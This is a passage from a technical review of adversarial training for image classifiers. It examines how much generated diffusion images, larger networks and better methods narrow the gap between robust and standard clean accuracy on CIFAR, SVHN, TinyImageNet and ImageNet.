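The last row shows the accuracy at which the generated images would have closed only two fifths of the gap, as the 500,000 images from Tiny Images did. A WRN-28-10 is very unlikely to improve that much, so the generated images almost certainly closed a larger share. There were also 40 times as many of them, and the network trained on them for 2,400 epochs.

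The lower limit on the gap was much higher with earlier generators. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16, trained on 100 million DDPM images, had 88.74% clean accuracy. The standard classifier that labeled those images had trained only on the original images and had 95.68%, 6.9 points more.

The same reasoning is not very informative for ViT-B/2. Transformers usually need a lot of data, so a standard ViT-B/2 trained on 50,000 images would probably be a poor baseline, and 50 million more images would probably improve it considerably. Giving the standard model the same extra data therefore matters more for transformers than for wide residual networks, and transformers now have the highest clean accuracy among adversarially trained networks.

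The lower limit on the gap is close to zero for ℓ2 attacks, where the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the largest change to any one value. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 128/255, or about 0.5 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 8/255 would give a length of about 1.7. Trained with 50 million generated images, Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 reached 95.16% clean accuracy and 83.63% robust accuracy under the ℓ2 budget. Its clean accuracy is within 0.1 points of Raghunathan and colleagues' standard network. If generated images raised the standard network's accuracy by a point, a gap of about a point would remain.

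### Clean accuracy at equal robust accuracy

Giving both networks the same data doesn't make the comparison fair, because an adversarially trained network can gain clean accuracy by becoming less robust. Hou and Liu measured this effect by training WRN-28-10 on the original CIFAR-10 images at several perturbation budgets and testing each network on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

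| Budget in training | Clean accuracy | Gap to standard network | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 95.37% | – | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 94.67% | 0.7 points | 14.12% |
| 2/255 | 93.22% | 2.2 points | 28.29% |
| 4/255 | 90.91% | 4.5 points | 39.79% |
| 8/255 | 86.40% | 9.0 points | 45.09% |

Halving the perturbation budget in training from 8/255 to 4/255 cut the clean-accuracy gap to 4.5 points. Raghunathan and colleagues' PGD-trained network had almost exactly the same gap when both it and the standard network had 500,000 extra images. But robust accuracy under PGD attacks was 39.79% for the network with the smaller budget and 58.5% for the one with extra images.

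Each further point of clean accuracy comes with a larger loss of robust accuracy. Moving from 8/255 to 4/255 gained 4.5 points of clean accuracy and lost 5.3 points of robust accuracy, while moving from 2/255 to 1/255 gained 1.5 points and lost 14.2.

RobustBench has more extreme examples. One WRN-28-10 from 2019, trained without extra data, has 92.80% clean accuracy, slightly more than Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million generated images. Its robust accuracy is 29.35%, compared with 67.31% for Wang and colleagues' model.

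Measuring the gap at equal robust accuracy also changes the estimate for the 500,000 unlabeled images, this time in favour of extra data. RST with PGD training used these images to raise both clean and robust accuracy, which closed two fifths of the gap and left 4.6 points. Robust accuracy rose by 12.7 points, and giving up that gain to return to the original 45.8% could raise clean accuracy further, so the gap at equal robustness should be smaller than 4.6 points. Raghunathan and colleagues did not train such a network, so the size of that gap is unknown.

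### Mixtures and networks that know the budget

Some methods raise clean accuracy by combining a robust model with a standard classifier. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method on RobustBench, combines the outputs of a ResNet-152 and an adversarially trained WRN-70-16 without training either further. The mixture has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 has 93.25% and 70.69% on its own. Both it and the adversarially trained model in MixedNUTS were trained with 50 million generated images. Adaptive smoothing, a similar method that uses a third network to control the mixing, reaches 95.23% and 68.06%.

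Mixing a standard classifier with a robust one adds about two points of clean accuracy and loses one to three points of robust accuracy. The gain comes from the standard classifier, and adversarial training uses no additional images. MixedNUTS also has higher clean accuracy than the standard WRN-28-10 on RobustBench, but the proper baseline would be the standard classifier it contains. RobustBench marks both mixtures as using extra data, so their standard classifiers may have trained on images that the robust ones did not.

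Hou and Liu's own method raises clean accuracy in another way. Their network takes the perturbation budget as a second input and uses it to rescale its internal features, which increases the parameter count by 4.6%. During training, they draw a random budget for each image, choosing zero more often than any other value. Without extra data, the resulting WRN-28-10 has 94.56% clean accuracy and 46.63% robust accuracy at 8/255 under PGD. This appears to narrow the gap to 0.8 points.

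However, the two figures come from different settings. The network reaches 94.56% when its second input is zero and 46.63% when that input is 8/255. A user does not know whether an attacker has altered a given image, so they must choose one setting for all images. A fair comparison would use the clean accuracy at 8/255. RobustBench's standard evaluation avoids the problem because it gives the classifier only the image.

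### Better methods without extra data

Training methods can also improve clean accuracy without much loss of robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the images that the model classified correctly but that a perturbation of less than 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. These images lie close to a decision boundary. Weakening or removing the training attacks on these images left robust accuracy almost unchanged, and suitably weakened attacks raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other images instead greatly reduced robustness.

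Raghunathan and colleagues list an earlier method, interpolated adversarial training, with an even larger gain. It also trains on blends of pairs of images, and it reaches 93.6% clean and 45.1% robust accuracy without extra data. Mądry and colleagues' network has about the same robust accuracy but 6.3 points less clean accuracy. The two networks differ in architecture, though, and a stronger attack than PGD could lower the robust accuracy of either. Raghunathan and colleagues call interpolated adversarial training and RST incomparable because RST has lower clean accuracy but much higher robust accuracy.

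These results make it harder to estimate how much of the gap comes from a lack of data. If a better training method recovers some clean accuracy on the same 50,000 images, a shortage of images was not the only cause of that loss. A study that adds data and changes the method at the same time cannot separate the two effects.

### An experiment that would settle the comparison

The missing experiment would vary the amount of data and keep everything else as equal as possible:

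1. Use one architecture throughout, such as WRN-28-10, and repeat the experiment with ViT-B/2. The 50 million generated images that Wang and colleagues released could supply the extra data, in sets of 0, 1, 5, 20 and 50 million.
2. Train a standard network on each set. Tune its training length and its share of original images separately, because settings chosen for adversarial training could handicap it.
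3. Train adversarial networks on each set with several values of the TRADES weight β, to measure how clean accuracy changes with robust accuracy.
4. Test them with AutoAttack and compare their clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy. For WRN-28-10, this level could be at most about 54%, the highest that Wang and colleagues' network reached without generated images. A second comparison at a higher level could leave out the smallest sets.
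5. Repeat each run several times. When Wang and colleagues trained the same WRN-28-10 five times with a million generated images, the standard deviation was 0.15 points for clean accuracy and 0.12 for robust accuracy.

If the gap at a fixed robust accuracy levels off above zero while the standard network also stops improving, the remaining gap comes from something other than limited data, such as the network's capacity or the training method.

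The standard networks would take the least compute of any part of this experiment. Standard training is typically more than ten times faster than adversarial training, so the control for a WRN-70-16 that takes two weeks to train adversarially would need little more than a day.

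## What generated images add that the training set lacks

The CIFAR-10 generator that Wang and colleagues used was trained only on the 50,000 images that the classifier already had, so its images add no new observations of real objects. Adding a million of them to the training data still raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained WRN-28-10 by 6.6 points. If adversarial training loses accuracy because it has too few images, it is not obvious why images derived from those same 50,000 restore so much of it.

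### What a generator cannot add

Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound for the Gaussian model applies to any procedure that turns n examples into a classifier, including one that fits a generator to those examples, samples a billion new ones and trains on everything. The bound therefore still holds when the learner adds generated data. Suppose a learner estimates the class centre θ* by averaging its examples, then samples new examples from a Gaussian around that estimate. As the samples accumulate, their average approaches the original estimate, including its error.

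Generated images can help only if the usual training method doesn't use all the information in the original images, or if the generator adds something from outside them, such as other data or a design suited to photographs.

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 leaves information in the training images unused. When Wang and colleagues trained without generated images, the training loss ended close to zero, and robust accuracy was nearly 60 points higher on training images than on test images. The network had largely memorized the attacked images. A diffusion model trained to remove noise from the same images could learn regularities that the classifier misses.

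### Generated images as substitutes for fresh photographs

If the generator's distribution were close enough to the real one, its samples would be nearly as good as new photographs. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* gives a bound for this. For a classifier h and an image x with label y, let r(x, y) be the distance from x to the nearest input that h labels as something other than y. It is zero if h already gets x wrong. The average of r over a distribution D, written R(h, D), measures how robust h is on D. For a real distribution D and a generated distribution D̃ with the same class proportions,

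$$R(h, D) \;\ge\; R(h, \tilde D) - W(D, \tilde D)$$

Here W is the conditional Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that images must move to turn one distribution into the other while keeping their classes.

The bound follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose each real image x is paired with a generated image x̃ of the same class, and z is the point nearest to x that h misclassifies. The distance from x̃ to z is at most the distance from x̃ to x plus r(x, y), so r(x̃, y) exceeds r(x, y) by no more than the distance between the paired images. Averaging over the pairing with the smallest average distance gives the bound.

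Suppose the distance from a generated image to the nearest image the network misclassifies averages 0.05, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. If W is 0.02, the average distance for real images is at least 0.03, or about 8/255. If W is more than 0.05, the bound guarantees nothing.

The bound holds for every classifier, however erratic, so it is probably very loose for the networks researchers train. It limits the loss of average robustness but not of clean accuracy, because a tiny shift can carry an image across a decision boundary. The 50,000 training images are also some distance W from the real distribution, and a generator that only copied them would be just as far away. The bound is therefore smaller for generated images than for the training images only if the generator's distribution is closer to the real one.

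The best training mixture suggests that generated images are somewhat less useful than new real ones. With a million generated images, Wang and colleagues got the highest clean and robust accuracy when originals filled 30% of each batch, although originals made up less than 5% of all the images. The network therefore saw each original about nine times as often as each generated image, which would make little sense if the two were equally useful. With five million generated images, a 20% share of originals did slightly better than 30%. The difference in usefulness cannot be large, though, because Wu and colleagues' transformer lost almost no accuracy when they removed the originals.

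Generated images can help adversarial training even when they are poor. Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, analysed how the generator's quality and the attacker's strength affect adversarial training with pseudo-labeled images. They found that a good generator helps greatly when attacks are strong, and that a poor one still helps to some extent. Gowal and colleagues also got gains from blurry images sampled from a Gaussian, so closeness to the real distribution can't fully explain why generated images help.

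### How much of the gain comes from stopping robust overfitting

In Wang and colleagues' 400-epoch runs, a million generated images raised WRN-28-10's last-epoch clean accuracy by 8.3 points and its robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Part of this gain comes from preventing the late decline in robust accuracy, which early stopping also avoids. Early stopping without generated images could recover about 2.0 of the clean points and 9.1 of the robust points, so preventing the decline accounts for about a quarter of the clean gain and half of the robust gain.

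The best epoch also came much later with generated images. With a larger batch and no generated images, the network peaked at epoch 86 of 400 and, in a run twice as long, at epoch 88 of 800. With 20 million generated images, it peaked at epoch 370 of 400 and at epoch 2,358 of 2,400.

A network can also overfit without any late decline, if it fits its training images much better than new ones even at its best epoch. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, studied this for networks with guaranteed robustness, whose design limits how far the output can move when the input moves by a given distance. If the leading class is far enough ahead of the next one, no attack within the budget can change the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with this guarantee.

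They trained four such designs on CIFAR-10 with one, five or ten million of the images that Wang and colleagues released. For each network, the table shows the run with the highest certified accuracy next to the same network trained without generated images.

| Network | Budget | Clean accuracy, without and with generated images | Certified accuracy, without and with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
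| LOT-L | ℓ2, 36/255 | 76.62% → 81.42% | 64.39% → 69.05% |
| GloroNet-L | ℓ2, 36/255 | 79.33% → 80.28% | 65.21% → 68.12% |
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.19% → 62.02% | 34.00% → 37.53% |
| SortNet with dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.38% → 53.29% | 39.72% → 41.32% |
| SortNet without dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.81% → 54.75% | 36.50% → 41.78% |

Generated images helped most in networks that, without them, had the largest gap between clean accuracy on training images and on test images. SortNet, trained for 3,000 epochs, is the clearest example. Without generated images, removing dropout widened the gap from 4.16 to 12.89 points and lowered certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44%. With generated images, certified accuracy was higher without dropout (41.71%) than with it (41.32%), since dropout was no longer needed and the network could use its full capacity. The relationship between gap and gain holds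 only within a design, because designs with the same gap gain different amounts.

Robust overfitting played almost no part in these results. Certified accuracy at the last epoch was on average less than half a point below its best, yet generated images raised it by as much as 5.28 points. At least for these networks, ordinary overfitting better explains the gain. Ten million generated images helped about as much as one million, while longer training gave the most consistent improvement.

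Clean accuracy did not always rise when overfitting fell. LOT-L and the ℓ∞-dist Net gained almost five points, but SortNet gained none and instead became robust to larger perturbations on the images it classified correctly.

### Knowledge from the generator without its images

The strongest evidence that a generator has learned useful information comes from Huang and colleagues, whose feature alignment raised a WRN-34-10's clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% without any generated images. On the same architecture, two methods aimed at robust overfitting, ADR and IKL, reached 86.11% and 85.31%. These methods improved clean accuracy by at most a third as much as alignment did.

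A simple linear classifier trained on the generator's frozen features, without any adversarial training, withstood small perturbations better than a standard network, though it was far less robust than an adversarially trained one. Like adversarially trained networks, it depended less on fine, high-frequency detail than a standard network does. Noise destroys such detail first, so a model that learns to remove noise plausibly learns to rely on coarser patterns. The generator learned this from the same photographs used in adversarial training, which fits the idea that adversarial training uses them poorly.

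### New photographs behind the generator

The TinyImageNet results show the effect of using a generator trained on more data than the classifier. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, with 200 classes and 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 per class in CIFAR-10. All the networks in the table are WRN-28-10s adversarially trained at 8/255.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
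|---|---|---|
| 100,000 originals | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| Originals and 1 million from an EDM trained on TinyImageNet | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| Originals and 1 million from a DDPM trained on ImageNet | 60.95% | 26.66% |
| Originals and 1 million from an EDM trained on ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% |

Gowal and colleagues trained the first and third networks, and Wang and colleagues trained the other two. The generator trained only on TinyImageNet added 2.1 points of clean accuracy, far less than the 6.6 points on CIFAR-10. Five hundred photographs of each class may be too few for a generator to learn much that the classifier does not. A generator of the same type trained on ImageNet added 13.6 points.

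That generator was trained on many more photographs of the same 200 classes. Since TinyImageNet comes from ImageNet, the generator may also have been trained on some of the test photographs, which would inflate the gain.

### Standard networks trained on the same generated images

These gains narrow the accuracy gap only if standard networks gain less from the same images. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) provide a rough version of this missing comparison in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. They studied random corruptions such as noise and blur, not attacks, but they trained standard networks on million-image sets that Wang and colleagues had released. The TinyImageNet set came from the ImageNet generator.

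| Dataset and extra images | Standard WRN-28-4 | Adversarial WRN-28-10 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 94.61% | 84.55% | 10.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, 1 million from a CIFAR-10 generator | 95.81% | 91.13% | 4.7 points |
| TinyImageNet, none | 61.95% | 51.56% | 10.4 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1 million from an ImageNet generator | 73.37% | 65.19% | 8.2 points |

On CIFAR-10, the standard network gained 1.2 points from generated images, the same as Raghunathan and colleagues' standard network gained from 500,000 real images. The generated images closed slightly more than half of the accuracy gap. On TinyImageNet, adversarial training gained twice as many points, but the gap shrank by only about a fifth because the standard network gained almost as much.

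The difference is clearer in the share of errors removed. On CIFAR-10, generated images removed 43% of the adversarially trained network's errors on clean images and 22% of the standard network's. On TinyImageNet they removed 28% and 30%. A generator trained on the classifier's own images seems mainly to help adversarial training, which uses those images badly, and so narrows the gap. A generator trained on new photographs helps both methods and leaves most of the gap in place.

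This comparison is rough. The standard networks are less than half as wide as the adversarially trained ones, so a standard WRN-28-10 would probably widen all four gaps. The training recipes also differ, and two datasets are too few to establish a general rule. Still, the contrast between the datasets is large enough that differences in width are unlikely to explain it.

### Whether image quality explains the gains

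Wang and colleagues conclude from their ablations that a low FID leads to high clean and robust accuracy. FID is computed by running the generated and real images through a pretrained network, fitting a Gaussian to each set of features, and comparing the means and spreads. It pools all the classes, so shuffling the labels would not change it, whereas the Wasserstein distance in the transfer bound compares the images class by class.

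Unconditional generators cannot be set to produce a chosen class, so a standard classifier labeled all their images. Comparing only these generators therefore keeps the labeling method the same. The first and last two rows of the table use EDM, and the other three use an older diffusion model with successively better sampling methods. Each WRN-28-10 was trained with a million images.

| Generator | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
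|---|---|---|---|
| EDM, 5 steps | 37.78 | 88.00% | 57.19% |
| Older model, original sampler | 10.06 | 86.97% | 60.53% |
| Older model, improved sampler | 4.03 | 87.82% | 61.29% |
| Older model, improved sampler and noise schedule | 2.98 | 88.09% | 61.46% |
| EDM, 10 steps | 2.64 | 89.40% | 61.92% |
| EDM, 20 steps | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |

Robust accuracy rises with every improvement in FID, but clean accuracy, which matters for the gap, does not. The images with the worst FID gave 88.00% clean accuracy, a percentage point more than images with an FID of 10.06 and about the same as images with an FID of 2.98. FID predicts clean accuracy well only among images from the same generator.

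The reported FID may also differ from the FID of the generated images used in training. Wang and colleagues measured 1.82 for the CIFAR-10 generator, but Siedel and colleagues measured 2.52 for the million images that Wang's group released. Siedel's group thinks the likely cause is filtering by classifier confidence. Selecting recognizable images this way seems to have made the set less like real photographs.

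Siedel and colleagues then deliberately made the FID much worse by giving generated images the colours and textures of paintings. On CIFAR-100, standard networks reached their highest clean accuracy and corruption robustness with 40% to 50% of the generated images restyled, which raised the FID from 3.32 to between 9.55 and 13.06. On TinyImageNet, networks trained only on generated images had the highest clean accuracy with 80% restyled, at an FID of 28.87. The TinyImageNet images that raised standard accuracy by 11 points already had an FID of 17.67 before any restyling.

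They conclude that FID alone is a poor guide to whether generated images will help. Their evidence comes from random corruptions and standard training, so it does not directly contradict the link between FID and robust accuracy under attack. Restyling is also a form of data augmentation, and augmentation did not help Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained networks once the training data included a million generated images.

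### Whether easier images help more

Generated images might help because they are easier to classify than real ones. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, give a theoretical reason. They start from the Gaussian model with n labeled examples and let the generator place the class centres at cθ* and −cθ*, so that a larger c makes the classes easier to tell apart. A classifier trained on the labeled and generated examples reaches at most 0.1% robust error if the number of generated examples is at least

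$$\tilde n \;\ge\; \frac{288\,n}{c}\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n}$$

With c = 1, this is Carmon and colleagues' requirement for unlabeled data, and doubling c halves that requirement. In the smaller of two simulations, training on real examples gave 90.2% clean and 68.4% robust accuracy, while training on synthetic examples with c = 1.5 gave 94.0% and 76.0%. The best training data therefore need not follow the real distribution.

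The theorem assumes away the main difficulty, because placing the centres at cθ* requires the direction of θ*, which the learner does not have. In practice, Ouyang and colleagues adjust each sampling step to push the pictures in a batch apart in a network's feature space. This guidance made little difference on CIFAR-10. Across two samplers and three sizes of generated set, clean accuracy rose in three comparisons and fell in three, by less than a percentage point each time. Robust accuracy rose in five of the six, also by less than a point.

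Their MNIST experiment is more informative because it held the training set at 5,000 images. They replaced some or all of the real images with images from a generator trained only on the real images in use. This improved both accuracies, even when they replaced every real image, so the improvement cannot come from having more images.

Huang and colleagues found indirect signs of the same effect on CIFAR-10. They counted how many directions in a network's feature space are needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. An adversarially trained WRN-28-10 needed 14 without generated images and 11 with them. They suggest the number may fall because generated images are easier to classify than real ones, as earlier work had reported, and they doubt that image quality is the main reason the images help. Aligning the network's features with the generator's raised the number from 14 to 42, so the generator's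 features and its images seem to help in different ways.

Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on the training set fell as they added generated images, and they inferred that some of the images are hard to classify robustly. But a network that cannot memorize millions of images will have lower training accuracy even if each image is easy, so the drop alone does not show that some images are hard.

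An experiment could separate the effects of ease and quality by drawing several training sets from one large pool of generated images. Some sets would match in FID but differ in how confidently a standard classifier recognizes them, and others would match in confidence but differ in FID. To test the role of the photographs behind the generator, researchers could train generators on 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, then give every classifier the same 10,000 originals and a million images from one of the generators. If images from the 10,000-image generator closed as much of the gap as those from the 50,000-image one, the gain would come from better use of the originals. Researchers would also have to train standard networks on every set, because results on TinyImageNet suggest that new photographs can raise both accuracies without bringing them much closer together.

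## How far the gains go with more data, larger models and harder datasets

When Wang and colleagues kept training length fixed, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off after the first million generated images, but longer training and larger networks raised it again. Researchers disagree about where the gains end and whether any accuracy gap remains at that point. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues ran an unusually large set of experiments on this question in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), but they modelled robust accuracy rather than the gap.

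### The training runs

Bartoldson and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with nearly the same recipe as Wang and colleagues, including TRADES with a penalty weight of 5. They varied three things:

- **Network size:** eight networks, from 6 million to 316 million parameters.
- **Number of images:** 5, 10, 30, 70 or 100 million generated images, with no originals.
- **Image quality:** seven generator settings, with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. Five were EDM with between 5 and 20 sampling steps, and the other two were newer methods that produce slightly better images.

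For three of the EDM settings they stopped at 30 million images. The full study covered 233 combinations of network and dataset.

Each network saw almost every image only once, so a larger dataset also meant longer training. Training on 100 million images takes 20 times as long as training on 5 million. The experiments therefore cannot separate the benefit of more distinct images from the benefit of longer training.

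### The fitted law

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images. They took its form from research on language models and added the effect of image quality. With their fitted values it reads

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. Worse images raise this remaining loss. They also make the second term smaller, so a set of poor images has less to gain from growing.

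L is the TRADES loss, so it mixes clean and robust performance. A straight line, fitted to the runs with the best generator, converts it to robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The formula also predicted the loss accurately for two generator settings that Bartoldson and colleagues left out of the fit. It was inaccurate for the worst images (FID 35.54), so they built a second, more complicated formula in which poor image quality limits the benefit of adding more images. They also excluded small networks trained on large sets of good images, because those networks underfitted. Including them barely changed the fitted values.

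### What limits the best network

Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to choose settings for larger runs. Their best network, WRN-94-16, has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million generated images, of which 300 million were distinct. They mixed in one original image for every seven generated ones. The network reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, the latter a record when the paper appeared in 2024.

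The formula gives 73.6% for a network of that size and that many images with an FID of 1.65. Removing one limit at a time from the formula shows what lowers the network's accuracy.

| Setting | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 366 million parameters, 500 million images, FID 1.65 | 73.6% |
| Unlimited images of the same quality | 79.3% |
| Unlimited images and unlimited network size | 83.7% |
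| Both unlimited, with an FID of 0 | 89.8% |

The last row is the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues forecast. Accuracy approaches it very slowly. Halving the data term takes about 20 times as many images, and halving the network term takes about 18 times as many parameters. Ten times as many images would add about 2.3 points to the best network's accuracy, and ten times as many parameters would add about 1.9.

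According to the formula, network size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. By that standard, Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 was too large for the number of images it trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation on a WRN-82-8, which has less than a third as many parameters and could therefore train on more than three times as many images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the WRN-70-16, but its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 93.11% compared with 93.25%. With the worst generator, most of any extra computation should instead go to a larger network.

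Matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 graphics processors. The best network used a little over 10²¹ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that further progress depends more on better algorithms and architectures than on scale.

The plateau is less certain than the slow progress. Going from 5 million to 100 million images only halves the data term, and no generator had an FID below 1.65, so the forecast extends well beyond the measurements. With perfect images, the paper's second formula leaves a loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which converts to a plateau of about 87%.

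### Clean accuracy in the same experiments

The formula predicts a mixed loss, which is then converted to robust accuracy, so it does not predict clean accuracy. If robust accuracy levels off at 90%, clean accuracy would be at least 90%, and the network could either match a standard network on clean images or trail it by several points.

The best WRN-94-16 has 3.0 points higher robust accuracy than Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16, but only 0.4 points higher clean accuracy. Most of the robust gain came from images that the network already classified correctly and that an attacker could no longer make it misclassify. A WRN-28-10 with standard training and no extra data reaches about 95%, so the clean accuracy gap between the WRN-94-16 and a comparable standard network is probably still at least 1.5 points.

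Changing the architecture did more for clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues' transformer ViT-L/2 is smaller than the WRN-94-16 and was trained on about as many images, counting repeats, but on only a sixth as many distinct generated ones. Its clean accuracy is still 2.1 points higher, and its robust accuracy is slightly higher. The optimizer and the TRADES weight also differed, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

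### Attacked images that people misclassify

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether part of the remaining robust error comes from the benchmark. Three members of their team and GPT-4 sorted the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack into the ten classes. Each rater also marked their confidence as low or high. The three people later classified the original images too.

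People classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, about 25% lower than their accuracy on the originals. If they had also recognized all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the forecast plateau. The match may be partly luck, because the human figure depends on attacks against one network.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, about 7% of the test set, counted as invalid. In 39% of these, most people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognizable picture of the wrong class. The rest had become too unclear to identify. Leaving out the invalid images raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

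The study is small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. The network misclassifies 632 of the 2,629 images even without an attack. Some of these may be hard for people too, so the attack may not have caused every invalid image. But the attacks targeted the network, and attacks designed to fool people could lower human accuracy further, so 90.46% does not measure human robustness.

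### What invalid images imply at 8/255

Raghunathan and colleagues' proof that the gap disappears with unlimited data assumes that perturbations never change the correct label. The invalid images are evidence that this assumption fails for some CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation size of 8/255. They also weaken the argument from human vision, since people are not fully robust to perturbations of this size either.

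These results are compatible with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. In CIFAR-10, the closest two images with different labels are more than six times 8/255 apart. But those distances are between photographs, and an attacked image is a new picture. A picture that people see as a dog can be within 8/255 of a photograph of a horse even if no photograph of a dog is that close.

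An accurate and robust classifier can still exist under the benchmark's definition. A classifier that gives each picture the label of the nearest photograph in the dataset would label the attacked horse correctly, because the original is far closer than any dog. It would disagree with people about what the picture shows but would have perfect clean and robust accuracy on these images. A network that always agreed with people would lose roughly 7 to 10 points of robust accuracy and no clean accuracy. The forecast plateau is therefore compatible with an accuracy gap of zero.

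Invalid images could still lower clean accuracy if they occur during training. In an example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten-step attack used for training turned a horse into something that people could take for a horse or a dog. Adversarial training would teach the network to call that picture a horse, which could make it worse at recognizing real dogs. More data would not solve this, because the attack would alter the new images in the same way. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from training but did not test whether this raises clean accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, weakening the training attacks on images near a decision boundary raised clean accuracy, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

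However, raters could identify 1,902 of the 2,629 images, so most of the network's errors have another cause. The network could improve a lot before it reaches the limits of the benchmark.

### CIFAR-100 and SVHN

Generated images help more on CIFAR-100, where adversarial training starts with a much larger gap. The table gives results at 8/255. The networks trained without extra images come from Gowal and colleagues, and the others from Wang and colleagues.

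| Dataset and network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | None | 60.86% | 30.03% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 70.21% | 38.69% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 68.06% | 35.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 72.58% | 38.83% |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | None | 92.87% | 56.83% |
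| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 95.19% | 61.85% |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 95.56% | 64.01% |

Hendrycks and colleagues' standard network reached 81.0% on CIFAR-100 without extra data. Generated images narrow the WRN-70-16's gap to that figure from 20.1 to 5.8 points, or by about 70%. But a standard network would probably benefit from the same images. On CIFAR-10, a million generated images removed 22% of a standard network's errors. The same reduction on CIFAR-100 would raise the standard network to about 85% and leave a gap of about 10 points, half the original.

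On CIFAR-100, more data and longer training together raised clean accuracy roughly twice as much as a larger network did. With a million images and the same training settings, replacing the WRN-28-10 with the WRN-70-16 added 2.2 points of clean accuracy and 3.0 points of robust accuracy. Going from one million to 50 million images, with four or five times as much training, added 4.5 points of clean accuracy on the smaller network and 5.0 on the larger one.

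On TinyImageNet, a generator trained on the dataset's own images added 2.1 points. A shortage of photographs per class cannot fully explain this small gain, because CIFAR-100 also has only 500 per class.

On SVHN, the first million generated images provided 2.3 of the 2.7 points gained in clean accuracy. Carmon and colleagues' standard network reached 96.6% when trained on the core set of 73,000 images, which would put the remaining gap at 1.0 point. It reached 98.2% when they added 531,000 real images with true labels. If generated images helped a standard network as much, the gap would be 2.6 points, but the networks in the two papers differ.

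### ImageNet

Generated images have helped less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even at a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* compares adversarial training with and without 4 million generated images, and also tests aligning the classifier's features with those of a diffusion model.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
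|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet only | 71.91% | 49.40% |
| ConvNeXt-B | With generated images | 74.40% | 54.34% |
| ConvNeXt-B | With generated images and alignment | 76.30% | 56.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 73.75% | 51.62% |
| ViT-B/16 | With generated images | 74.67% | 54.88% |
| ViT-B/16 | With generated images and alignment | 76.86% | 55.53% |

Generated images added 2.5 points of clean accuracy to ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, but only 0.9 to the transformer. Alignment without generated images added 2.6 points to ConvNeXt-B and 2.5 to the transformer, so it helped the transformer much more than the images did.

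The paper does not include standard training of ConvNeXt-B or ViT-B/16. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that three sizes of another transformer, XCiT, reached 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65% clean accuracy with standard training, and that adversarial training lowered this by about 10 points. Even with generated images, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 are about 8 points below the largest standard XCiT in clean accuracy. The gap to standard versions of the same two networks may be larger, because both started from DINOv3, a strong pretrained model that standard training could also start from.

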